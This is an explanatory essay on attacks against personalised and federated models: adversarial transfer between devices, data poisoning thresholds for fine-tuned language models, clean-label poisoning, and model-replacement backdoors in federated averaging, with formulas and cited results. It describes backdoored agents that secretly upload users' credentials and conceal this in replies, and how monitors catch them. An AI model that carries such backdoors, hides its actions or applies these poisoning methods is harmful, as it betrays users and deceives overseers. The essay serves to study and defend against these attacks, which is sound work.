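The other two datasets were CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, and a collection of real and fake news articles. On CelebA, accuracy under insider attack was 0% for the shared model, 13% for the personalised models and 37% for the local ones. On the news articles, it was 0%, 26% and 23% respectively. Local training gave the best ordinary accuracy on the news articles (79%, against 61% for the shared model), so there isn't always a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, results on that dataset varied by around 30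 points between devices.

Both measures of similarity fit the CIFAR-10 results. Kim and colleagues report gradient alignment on a scale where zero means identical gradients, and they found 0 for the shared model, 0.78 for the personalised models and 1.31 for the local ones. The values look like angles in radians. If so, the last two are about 45 and 75 degrees, and a transferred attack would have about 71% of the effect of a direct one between personalised models and 26% between local ones. The average boundary distance in the direction of an attack was 0 for the shared model, 4.48 for the personalised models and 24.0 for the local ones. The average for personalised models nearly equals the attack's whole budget, but the distance varied so much between devices that many attacks still succeeded.

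### More private training, less transfer

The personalised models in this experiment differ from those on a phone that fine-tunes its own copy. FedEM trains three shared models, and each device $c$ combines them using its own mixing weights:

$$h_c = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m} \, h_m$$

An insider knows all three models $h_m$ and lacks only the victim's weights $\pi_{c,m}$. Fine-tuning would hide more from the attacker because it changes the model's parameters.

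Kim and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what a phone would do, in which each device continued training on its own data after the shared training had finished. The longer the devices trained, the less often attacks transferred between them, but accuracy eventually fell because the models overfitted. When the shared model had had adversarial training, the extra local training raised resistance to insiders to about the level of pFedDef.

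Retraining on the device can hinder attackers as well as help them. It gives them writable weights and stored examples to target, but each night of training also moves the phone's model away from the copy they can study. How far it moves depends on the data. A few dozen corrections may change the model too little to affect whether an attack transfers, and nobody seems to have measured transfer between models whose training data differs by so few photos.

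Owners with similar data probably get less protection. When Kim and colleagues made the devices' data more alike, the personalised models without adversarial training became easier to attack. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. They prove an upper limit on how much the loss on an adversarial example can differ between the attacker's model and the victim's. The limit is lower when the two devices have more similar label proportions.

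That theorem helps attackers more than defenders. If the limit is small, the victim's loss has to be close to the attacker's, so a strong attack should also work on the victim's device. If the limit is large, the losses can differ but may still be close, so having unusual photos doesn't guarantee protection.

### pFedDef and attackers who work together

pFedDef, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, combines FedEM with adversarial training. The target share of perturbed examples on each device was 50%. A device without enough computing power can craft fewer, and devices with similar data and power to spare then craft more to compensate. This sharing helped most when few devices had spare power.

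pFedDef kept 48% accuracy against insiders, compared with 30% for a single shared model with adversarial training, a relative improvement the paper reports as 60%. However, pFedDef lowered ordinary accuracy from 80% to 66%, and the shared model did better against outsiders. On CelebA, pFedDef matched the shared model's ordinary accuracy of 78% and raised accuracy under insider attack from 18% to 35%.

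Combining personalisation with adversarial training works because personalisation leaves attackers without an exact copy of the target model, and adversarial training makes the remaining attacks less effective. When all devices share one model, every attacker can run PGD on the exact model that adversarial training was meant to protect. Adversarial training also moved the devices' models further apart, raising the average boundary distance in the direction of an attack from 4.48 to 32.7. Perturbing more than 30% of the training examples or running more than five PGD steps added little robustness, so a phone could save some computation.

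Several attackers working together can undo part of the protection that personalisation gives. Kim and colleagues had up to three devices with different kinds of data perturb the same picture, then averaged the perturbations. The attack fooled undefended personalised models more often as more devices contributed.

The gradient formula suggests why. Suppose any two personal models have gradients with a cosine of 0.5, because half of each squared gradient is common to all the models and the rest is unrelated. Averaging three attackers' gradients keeps the common part and cancels some of the rest, which raises the cosine with a fourth model to

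$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 + 0.5/3}} \approx 0.61$$

With a very large number of attackers, it would approach 0.71. One person could probably get a similar result by fine-tuning several copies of the shared model on different photo collections. pFedDef resisted the combined attacks, presumably because its training had also weakened the models' response to the common part.

### When transfer falls because the model got worse

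A personal model can resist transferred attacks because of a flaw, its reliance on shortcuts that predict the label in one user's data but not elsewhere. For example, a model might recognise receipts by the kitchen table on which one user always photographs them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied such shortcuts in *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*.

The clearest experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on 50 simulated devices. Each device coloured its digits by label, using one of two schemes. For example, red might go with 0 in one scheme and with 1 in the other. The shared model learned from devices with both schemes, so colour helped little and the model had to rely on shape. Each device then fine-tuned the model on its own digits, where colour did predict the label.

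Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy differed by 0.5 percentage points between the two schemes. Afterwards the gap was 28.5 points, and accuracy in the worse scheme had fallen from 84.7% to 70.4%. As the gap grew, fewer of the attacks built on the shared model also fooled the personal models. Because the shared model used shape, PGD had mostly damaged the shapes, and the personal models could still use the colours.

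In a made-up example, a model adds two weighted features, shape and colour, and classifies a digit correctly if the score is positive. Both features have a value of 1 for this digit. In the shared model, shape has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0, so the score is 2, and an attack of size 1 on shape reduces it to zero. Fine-tuning raises the colour weight to 2 and the score to 4. An attacker who still targets only shape then needs an attack of size 2, while one who knows the new weights can change both features with an attack of size 1.41. In the other colour scheme, where colour has a value of −1, the fine-tuned model's score is zero even without an attack.

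Wang and colleagues based a remedy on this pattern. They craft adversarial examples on the shared model once, before fine-tuning, and penalise the personal model when its outputs on them differ from the shared model's. A second penalty keeps the personal weights close to the shared ones. On the coloured digits, the accuracy gap fell from 28.5 points to 8.1, and accuracy in the worse scheme rose to 87.0%, slightly above the shared model's. Averaged over four datasets, the gap fell from 18.38 points to 3.42.

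The remedy is designed to keep the personal model open to attacks that work on the shared one. On the digits, it raised the success rate of transferred attacks from 56.1% to 68.2%. A developer who judged personal models only by how well they resist transferred attacks would therefore choose the ones that had learned the colours. Low transfer doesn't prove that a model relies on shortcuts, since fine-tuning can also change the gradient's direction for good reasons. The developer can check for shortcuts by testing the model on pictures taken in other settings, although a phone may not have any.

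### An attacker who has the personal model

None of this protects a phone whose adapter or weights have been stolen. The thief can run PGD on the personal model, so the angle in the formula is zero and only the size of the gradient matters. Kim and colleagues didn't test this case. The 48% for pFedDef is accuracy under attacks crafted on other devices' models, and it would probably be lower against an attacker who has the victim's model.

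The remedy for shortcuts raised the success rate of transferred attacks by 12 percentage points, but that of direct attacks by only 2.3, from 47.8% to 50.1%. The direct rates are low partly because Wang and colleagues chose a small attack budget so that only 30% to 50% of attacks would succeed.

The gap between direct and transferred attacks can be far larger. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 models to recognise manipulated faces. They attacked each undefended model with examples built on that model and with examples built on the others, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, succeeded 99.78% of the time directly but only 7.21% on average when transferred. A second method, which makes perturbations survive small rotations, shifts and noise, succeeded 99.96%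 of the time directly and 19.52% on average when transferred.

Those averages also understate how often attacks would transfer for a persistent attacker. Mamede and colleagues found that for 96.37% of pictures, at least one of the other models could produce a successful attack. The share was still 64.48% when they left out every model that shared the target's architecture or had seen all of its training data. These are upper limits, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which version of a picture would work, but someone who can post many versions in a group chat may not need to know. The insider results from Kim and colleagues are also averages over attackers, so a victim could do worse against the best-matched of the 39 other devices than the table suggests.

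### From public base models to fine-tuned ones

Recent experiments on public base models come closer to the photo app in one way, because the attacker has only the original model and the victim has fine-tuned it privately. Mamede and colleagues found that when two detectors had the same kind of pre-training, transfer rates were 9.39 points higher under AutoAttack and 21.25 points higher under the second method, with other known differences held fixed. Similarly, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks built on a language model's own public base carry over to its fine-tuned versions better than attacks built on unrelated models.

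Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models. Their simplest attack doesn't need to know the victim's classes. It runs PGD on the base model $B$ and pushes the features of the perturbed picture $\tilde{x}$ as far as possible from those of the original $x$:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; 1 - \cos\big(B(x), B(\tilde{x})\big)$$

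In the photo app, this attacker wouldn't need to know which albums the owner had created. The attack was nearly as successful as a direct attack. Having the base model's weights also helped about as much as knowing everything about the victim's training except the resulting weights. The paper's claim to beat strong black-box attacks is less impressive, because those attacks were limited to ten queries of the victim's model per picture and usually need thousands.

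Arakelyan and colleagues also used other fine-tuned versions of the same base model to build attacks. These attacks worked very well on victim models when only the last layers had been trained, and much less well when all the weights had been trained.

In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) found the same difference in models that classify brain-wave recordings. Their attacker had a public base model and 20 labelled recordings per class, and never queried the victim's model. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 31.78 points when the victim had trained only the last layer and by 14.02 points when it had fine-tuned the whole model.

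Some of these models learned from a single person's recordings, so they are unusually close to a personal model on a phone. Their average drops were about 36.5 and 19.1 points. Full fine-tuning didn't protect them reliably. One model that classifies imagined movements fell from 49.80% to 4.56%, while another on the same task fell only from 56.35% to 49.01%.

This complicates the choice of which weights a phone should train. In experiments by Hua and colleagues, training only the last layer preserved far more of a robust shared model's resistance to attack than full fine-tuning did. An ordinary shared model has little resistance to preserve, and if the phone trains only the last layer, the attacker's copy of the shared model remains almost identical to the network they need to fool. Full fine-tuning would make that copy less useful, but only as long as the new weights stay secret.

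## Poisoning the data that one user's model learns from

An attacker without access to the personal weights can still change them by sending the owner something the phone will learn from. A picture in a group chat, a file in a shared folder or an email can end up among the training examples. Someone who borrows the unlocked phone can also add false corrections by moving a few pictures to the wrong album.

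### From an email to a changed filter

Spam filters that learn from one person's mail have faced this problem for about twenty years. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) examined claims that spammers could "poison" such filters by adding ordinary words to their messages. The security company Postini, for example, argued that users who corrected the filter would teach it to treat those ordinary words as signs of spam.

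Suppose an attacker wants a shop owner to miss emails from a supplier. The attacker sends her ten junk emails that all contain the word "quotation", and she correctly marks them as spam. The filter learns to associate "quotation" more strongly with spam, so it may send the supplier's next quotation to the spam folder.

A simple filter scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in wanted mail:

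$$s = \frac{n_S/N_S}{n_S/N_S + n_H/N_H}$$

Here $n_S$ of the $N_S$ spam emails and $n_H$ of the $N_H$ wanted emails contain the word. A score near 1 indicates spam. If the owner has 50 emails of each kind, and "quotation" appears in ten of the wanted ones and none of the spam, its score is 0. The ten junk emails raise it to 0.45. If she had 1,000 emails of each kind, with the word in 200 of the wanted ones, the same ten would raise it only to 0.05. The filter combines the scores of many words, so one word rarely decides whether an email is marked as spam, but a small mailbox is easier to poison.

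Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving specific emails.

### Number or share

Five planted examples make up 5% of a training set of 100 examples, but only 0.05% of a set of 10,000. This share matters for a filter that counts words, because its formula uses proportions. For a neural network, which learns in steps, the absolute number of planted examples can matter more.

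Suppose a phone makes $E$ passes over $n$ examples in batches of $B$, and $m$ of the examples are planted. It takes $En/B$ steps. An average batch contains $Bm/n$ planted examples, each of which moves the weights by $\eta/B$ times its gradient $g$. If $g$ stays roughly the same, the planted examples move the weights by a total of

$$\frac{En}{B} \cdot \frac{Bm}{n} \cdot \frac{\eta}{B} \, g = \frac{E \, m \, \eta}{B} \, g$$

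The dataset size $n$ cancels out because adding clean data makes planted examples rarer in each batch but also adds training steps. This account is rough because gradients shrink as the model learns, and clean examples may move the weights in the opposite direction.

The main evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter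 model's training text.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a phone does. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German whenever a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three datasets, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

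With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of planted examples needed from 90 to 20. The formula above correctly predicts a drop, but to about six.

So collecting more data may not dilute an attack on an owner's model, and five planted examples in 100 might be too few to work, despite their large share. But the smallest dataset had 1,000 examples, and these fine-tuning runs made one pass through the data. A phone with 100 examples might make 20 passes, so the model would see each planted example 20 times. If repeats worked as well as new examples, five planted examples would have the effect of 100, but these experiments didn't test that.

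### What the 2026 studies changed

More complicated behaviour takes more planted examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to act as a software agent that secretly uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 planted examples, even when these made up almost half the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

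The share of planted examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When planted examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the backdoor behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who fills a small dataset with planted examples may therefore reveal the attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also planted a backdoor that runs commands, but they poisoned the original training data, so the backdoor had to survive the developer's later training on clean data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts that contained a certain kind of file path. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. The poisoned text came to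 about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, so the 250-document figure doesn't generalise to all backdoors.

Success also depends on which examples the attacker plants. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of planted examples, keeping their number, the model and the clean data fixed, and success ranged from 3% to 80%. To find effective sets of examples, they trained a second model on the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs. Someone attacking a stranger's phone could do similar runs on their own copy of the shared model, but wouldn't have the stranger's clean data.

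Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Each request for a list included the name "Michael". The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or none, to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael.

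They explain this with a regression model, and a small made-up version shows the idea. Every planted example contains both a task (continuing a list) and a trigger (the name). Give the task a feature value of 3 and the trigger a value of 1, and let training find the smallest weights $u$ and $v$ for which

$$3u + v = 1$$

The solution is $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.1$, so the task accounts for 90% of the German and the name for 10%. A request for a story that contains the name but not the task therefore produces little German. Clean lists add the condition $3u = 0$, because they contain the task without any German. Then $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so the name alone is enough to produce the German.

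The effect also appeared in a small classifier for handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues planted 500 digits from 0 to 4 in the training data, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. In the photo app, an owner who correctly files many cats without stickers could be helping the model link the sticker to the false label. The attack still needed a minimum number of planted examples, however much clean data there was.

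*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives another, theoretical reason not to rely on the share of the data that is poisoned. In its simplified model, raising that share strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

For fine-tuned language models, the number of planted examples predicts success better than their share of the training data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour, the learning rate and the examples chosen. For assistants that look up stored documents instead of retraining, success does seem to depend on the share. *FORGE* (2026), which describes an attack on research agents, found that success depended on the planted documents' share of everything the agent retrieved. Two or three planted documents were enough in a small local collection.

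### When one picture is enough

Image classifiers that retrain only their last layer can be much easier to poison. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made such a model misclassify one chosen picture by adding one other, correctly labelled picture to its training data.

Suppose an attacker wants the photo app to file a particular receipt under "cats". The attacker takes a photo of a cat, $b$, and changes it slightly so that the shared model computes nearly the same features for it as for the receipt, $t$:

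$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f$ stands for all the layers below the last one. The first term brings the picture's features close to the receipt's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the cat. The owner sees a cat and files it under "cats". When the phone retrains the last layer, it has to move the boundary between the two albums to put this picture on the cat side, and the receipt ends up on that side too, although the attacker never altered it.

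Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a classifier that separated dogs from fish, with 1,801 training pictures including the planted one. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, while ordinary accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly. A model trained on a phone with 48 photos and a thousand features per photo can do this even more easily.

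Training every layer made the attack harder, because the network could change its features and separate the planted picture from the target. When the researchers trained every layer in a different experiment on small photos, they needed about 50 planted pictures and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

Later tests were less favourable to attackers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the version with 50 planted pictures, which succeeded 92% of the time. The success rate fell to 51% when they trained with random crops and flips, a standard technique, and to 7% when they merely mirrored the target picture. Some of the planted pictures were also too distorted to recognise as cats.

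Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared several attacks under the same conditions. They retrained the last layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255.

| Attack | Success when the attacker knows the frozen layers | Success when the attacker doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision (the method above) | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% |
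| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |

The two polytope attacks use several planted pictures whose features surround the target's. The middle column applies to a phone that retrains only the last layer, because the frozen layers come from the shared model. These figures also had no consistent relation to the share of planted pictures. When the researchers kept that share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, the results followed no common trend across the attacks.

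The success of a poisoning attack varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from scratch with 1% of the pictures poisoned. For pictures of planes, the attack worked 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations of picture and false label, but failed in most trials for 17%. Pictures that a clean model classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. This suggests that an attacker could more easily get a receipt filed under "invoices" than under "cats".

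### What gets in the attacker's way

As in the photo app, the owner usually chooses the labels in other apps. An assistant that learns to draft replies trains on the owner's own replies, so an attacker can choose the incoming message but not the answer. To reproduce the experiment with harmful requests, the attacker would need the owner to write dozens of harmful answers. At most, the attacker could ask questions that invite a predictable reply. An attacker would have far more control over an app that also trained on the text of received messages.

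Short training runs may also help. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which poisons fine-tuning data so that an emotional writing style sets off the backdoor, explicitly doesn't claim that its attack works with extremely few training steps. But short runs aren't necessarily safe. In the experiment with dogs and fish, most of the damage came in the first of 100 passes.

Attackers also have to guess what other photos the owner has, which pictures the owner will correct and when the phone will train. Feature collision doesn't require the training data, but it does require the exact target picture, so the target can't be a photo that the owner hasn't taken yet. A backdoor avoids this problem, but the attacker later has to get the model to process a picture containing the trigger.

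If the phone sends nothing back to the server, all this effort affects only one person. That makes mass attacks unattractive, but someone whom an attacker has singled out is still at risk. If the phone sends updates, planted data can affect the shared model. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoning 2% of each participant's examples gave the attack a success rate above 70%.

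### Downloaded adapters

Most of these limits no longer apply if the owner installs an adapter that somebody else trained, for example to give an assistant a certain writing style. An attacker who trains the adapter chooses every example, every label and the length of training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who only contributes data usually has to poison 5% of the dataset or less to avoid notice, while a malicious model builder can poison all of it.

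Pallakonda and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. From the trigger date on, their poisoned agents uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of requests and, under standard settings, never mentioned the uploads in their replies. The agents' benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can make a backdoored copy of a popular adapter without its training data. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), popular image adapters on the sharing site Civitai can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or millions of times, and such sites generally don't check adapters for backdoors.

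Checking an adapter may be easier than checking the data behind it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes 20 statistics from an adapter's weight matrices and feeds them to a simple classifier. The classifier separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly for three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, which is small enough for a phone. An attacker who knew the statistics might be able to train a poisoned adapter that passes the check. A clean adapter might also look unusual if it was trained on only a few dozen of the owner's messages.

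*LoRA-Patch* (2026) tries to repair a poisoned adapter by realigning its weights with those of the trusted base model. It built each patch within 20 seconds and left the base model unchanged.

A phone can also monitor an agent's actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every command and passes suspicious ones to a language model. With a 2-billion-parameter language model, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, all the malicious commands contained the same upload, so this isn't evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. The monitor also doesn't help with a photo app, where the only symptom is a misfiled picture.

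### Checks on the phone's own training data

The simplest check is to restrict where examples come from. The photo app could learn only from pictures taken with the phone's camera, which would exclude pictures from group chats and shared albums. An owner with 48 corrections might lose half of them, and the model would learn less about pictures that friends send. The rule also doesn't stop someone holding the phone from making false corrections.

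A limit on each source loses less data. The app could accept at most two pictures from any one contact, so an attacker who needed 50 would have to control 25 contacts. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because a 5% limit on 1,000 messages lets through 50, the number at which the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo began to work. When one picture is enough for feature collision, no limit above zero stops it.

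Outlier filters look for examples that don't fit. The altered cat photo should stand out because it is labelled "cats" but its features resemble a receipt's. The owner's honest corrections stand out for the same reason. The hairless cat needed correcting because the shared model's features didn't match its label, so a strict filter would throw out the examples that make personalisation useful. An album with only three pictures is also too small to establish what is normal there.

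Filters can fail even with plenty of data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned text that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Clarke and colleagues' result suggests that checking examples one at a time can fail because the same examples can be harmless alone but harmful in a mixture.

Picking out examples that are definitely clean may work better than looking for poisoned ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) did this without a mistake in 212 of 225 tests, with 10% to 30% of one class poisoned. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods for detecting or repairing a poisoned model need a small clean set, which the selected examples can provide.

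The phone can also test each update on examples it has held back. Nelson and colleagues proposed a version for spam filters that measures how each email affects the filter and leaves out those that do a lot of harm. The test is unreliable with few examples. Suppose the model classifies 90% of pictures correctly after a good update and 70% after a badly poisoned one, and the phone accepts an update if the model makes at most one mistake on ten held-back pictures. The phone would reject 26% of the good updates and accept 15% of the poisoned ones. With 100 pictures and a limit of 20 mistakes, both error rates would be below 2%, but the owner has corrected fewer than 100 pictures in total.

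A targeted attack would pass anyway. The single planted picture in the dog-and-fish test lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one extra mistake in 500 pictures.

Going back to an earlier model is the only remedy that scarce data makes easier. If the phone records which contact each example came from, it can delete everything from a suspicious contact and retrain from the shared model. Retraining is quick with 48 photos and only the last layer to train, and the deleted photos have no effect on the new model. But the owner first has to notice that something is wrong, and a misfiled receipt looks like an ordinary mistake.

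## How one device can alter the shared model

If phones send updates to a server, a malicious phone can affect everyone who receives the next version of the shared model. The size of the effect depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can rewrite the app's training code can send the server any update, and can plant a backdoor in a single round from one phone if the server simply averages the updates. If the attacker can only put bad examples on the phone, the app still computes the update from them, and among updates from millions of phones it has little effect on the shared model.

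### Replacing the model in one round

Suppose ten phones take part in a round, each with the same number of examples. One of the shared model's weights is 0.50, and the attacker has trained a backdoored copy in which it is 0.80. If the attacker sends 0.80 and the nine honest phones send about 0.50, the average is 0.53 and most of the backdoor is lost. So the attacker sends 3.50 instead:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 3.50}{10} = 0.80$$

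The same trick works for every weight at once. In federated averaging, the server adds the weighted updates $\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$ to the current weights $w_t$. Let $a$ be the attacker's phone and $w^*$ the backdoored model. Setting the new shared weights equal to $w^*$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{n_a}\left[(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k\right] \approx \frac{n}{n_a}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

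The attacker can't see the honest updates, so the attacker leaves out their sum and hopes it is small. In the example, $n/n_a$ is 10 and the desired change is 0.30, so the update is 3.00. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and called it model replacement.

The attack works only if the server accepts updates of any size and combines them with a plain average. Norm clipping would shrink the update of 3.00 before it was averaged. Using the median instead of the average would also stop the attack, since the median of nine values of 0.50 and one of 3.50 is still 0.50.

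The honest updates must also nearly cancel out, which tends to happen when training is almost finished. If each honest phone raises the weight by 0.02, the result is 0.818, close to the target. Early in training, each might raise it by 0.20, making the result 0.98.

An attacker who doesn't know how many phones are in the round can try a larger multiplier each time their phone takes part and check whether the backdoor appears in the next shared model. This takes several rounds, and one phone may not be included in enough of them. But the multiplier doesn't have to be exact. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor worked well with multipliers below the calculated value, and multipliers above it didn't ruin the model.

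### Cars that become birds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried the attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by 100 simulated participants, with ten taking part in each round. They wanted the shared model to label certain cars as birds. The triggers were features already present in some photos: green paint, racing stripes, or a vertically striped wall behind the car. Nobody has to edit a picture to trigger this kind of backdoor. A similar attack on the photo app would make the model misfile every receipt from one particular shop.

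The attacker's phone trained on ordinary pictures mixed with trigger pictures, so that the backdoored model would still do its normal job. It used a lower learning rate than the honest phones to stay close to the shared model. It then multiplied its update by 100 rather than ten, because the server in this experiment applied only a tenth of the average change in each round.

After one malicious update, the shared model labelled almost 100% of the trigger pictures as birds, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't drop. When the attacker only poisoned the training data, without scaling the update, one round did not plant the backdoor.

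Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each trigger on 1,000 pictures, but these were all rotated and cropped versions of only three photos held back from training. They also gave no honest participant any pictures with the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to plant and keep.

Their second experiment used a task closer to what a phone keyboard does. They trained a next-word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant and choosing 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One scaled update again raised the backdoor's success rate to nearly 100%. An attacker could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with at least 90% success, while the model's ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

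Some sentences needed a much larger update than others. The update for "is delicious" had a size (norm) of 53.3, compared with 89.5 for the rarer "is palatable". Replacing "is" at the end of the trigger with the less common "tastes", while keeping "delicious", reduced the size to 26.7. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would therefore choose an unusual trigger followed by a common word.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the share of participants the attacker controlled and averaged the results over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, controlling the code of 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, controlling 0.01% of participants, or about eight people, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many participants an attacker would need to match this by poisoning data alone, with 400 in the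 introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results. By either figure, controlling the code cut the number of participants needed by a factor of at least 50.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Honest phones keep training the shared model after the attack, which can gradually erase the backdoor even if nobody has detected it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the one for green cars. They suggest that green cars resemble the honest participants' own pictures, so ordinary updates are more likely to overwrite what the model learned about them. Similarly, the model soon stopped ending the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", although even this backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds.

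Rare sentences last longer because of how phones update the word predictor. About 94% of its weights store representations of individual words, and a phone updates only those for words that occur in its own data. If hardly anyone types "Astoria", hardly any honest phone updates the weights that the attacker changed.

How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when it was planted. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the model quickly lost backdoors planted at the very start, when honest updates were large and pointed in similar directions. Backdoors planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

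In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the one-round attack on four image datasets, using small pixel patterns as triggers. Without further attacks, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100 rounds on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10 it faded and then came back, reaching nearly 70% by round 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar dip and recovery on the same dataset, which they attribute to the malicious update moving the model into a region from which ordinary training often leads back to the backdoor.

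A second attacker can also erase the first attacker's backdoor. When Nguyen and colleagues had eight independent attackers replace the model in turn, ten rounds apart, each backdoor had nearly vanished by the time the next attacker arrived. On Tiny-ImageNet, the repeated replacements also reduced ordinary accuracy to 0.5%, no better than guessing among the 200 classes, so a developer who tested the model would not release it.

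If 2,000 rounds of training take five days, a backdoor that lasts about 100 rounds survives for six hours. The attacker's phone therefore has to be chosen near the end of training, just before the developer picks the version to ship. If each round uses 1,000 phones chosen at random from a million, one phone has about a 10% chance of taking part in the last 100 rounds. It has about an 86% chance of taking part at least once in all 2,000, so an attacker with a durable backdoor has much better odds.

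### What share of phones can an attacker control?

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues at Google questioned how well these results apply to real systems. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, and training on those examples counteracted the backdoor.

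Sun and colleagues compared having an attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of participants (about 113 people), with having one in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33% (about 11 people). The attack weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of participants. It also became harder as the attacker targeted more writers, because the model had to learn more exceptions while staying accurate on everyone else's digits.

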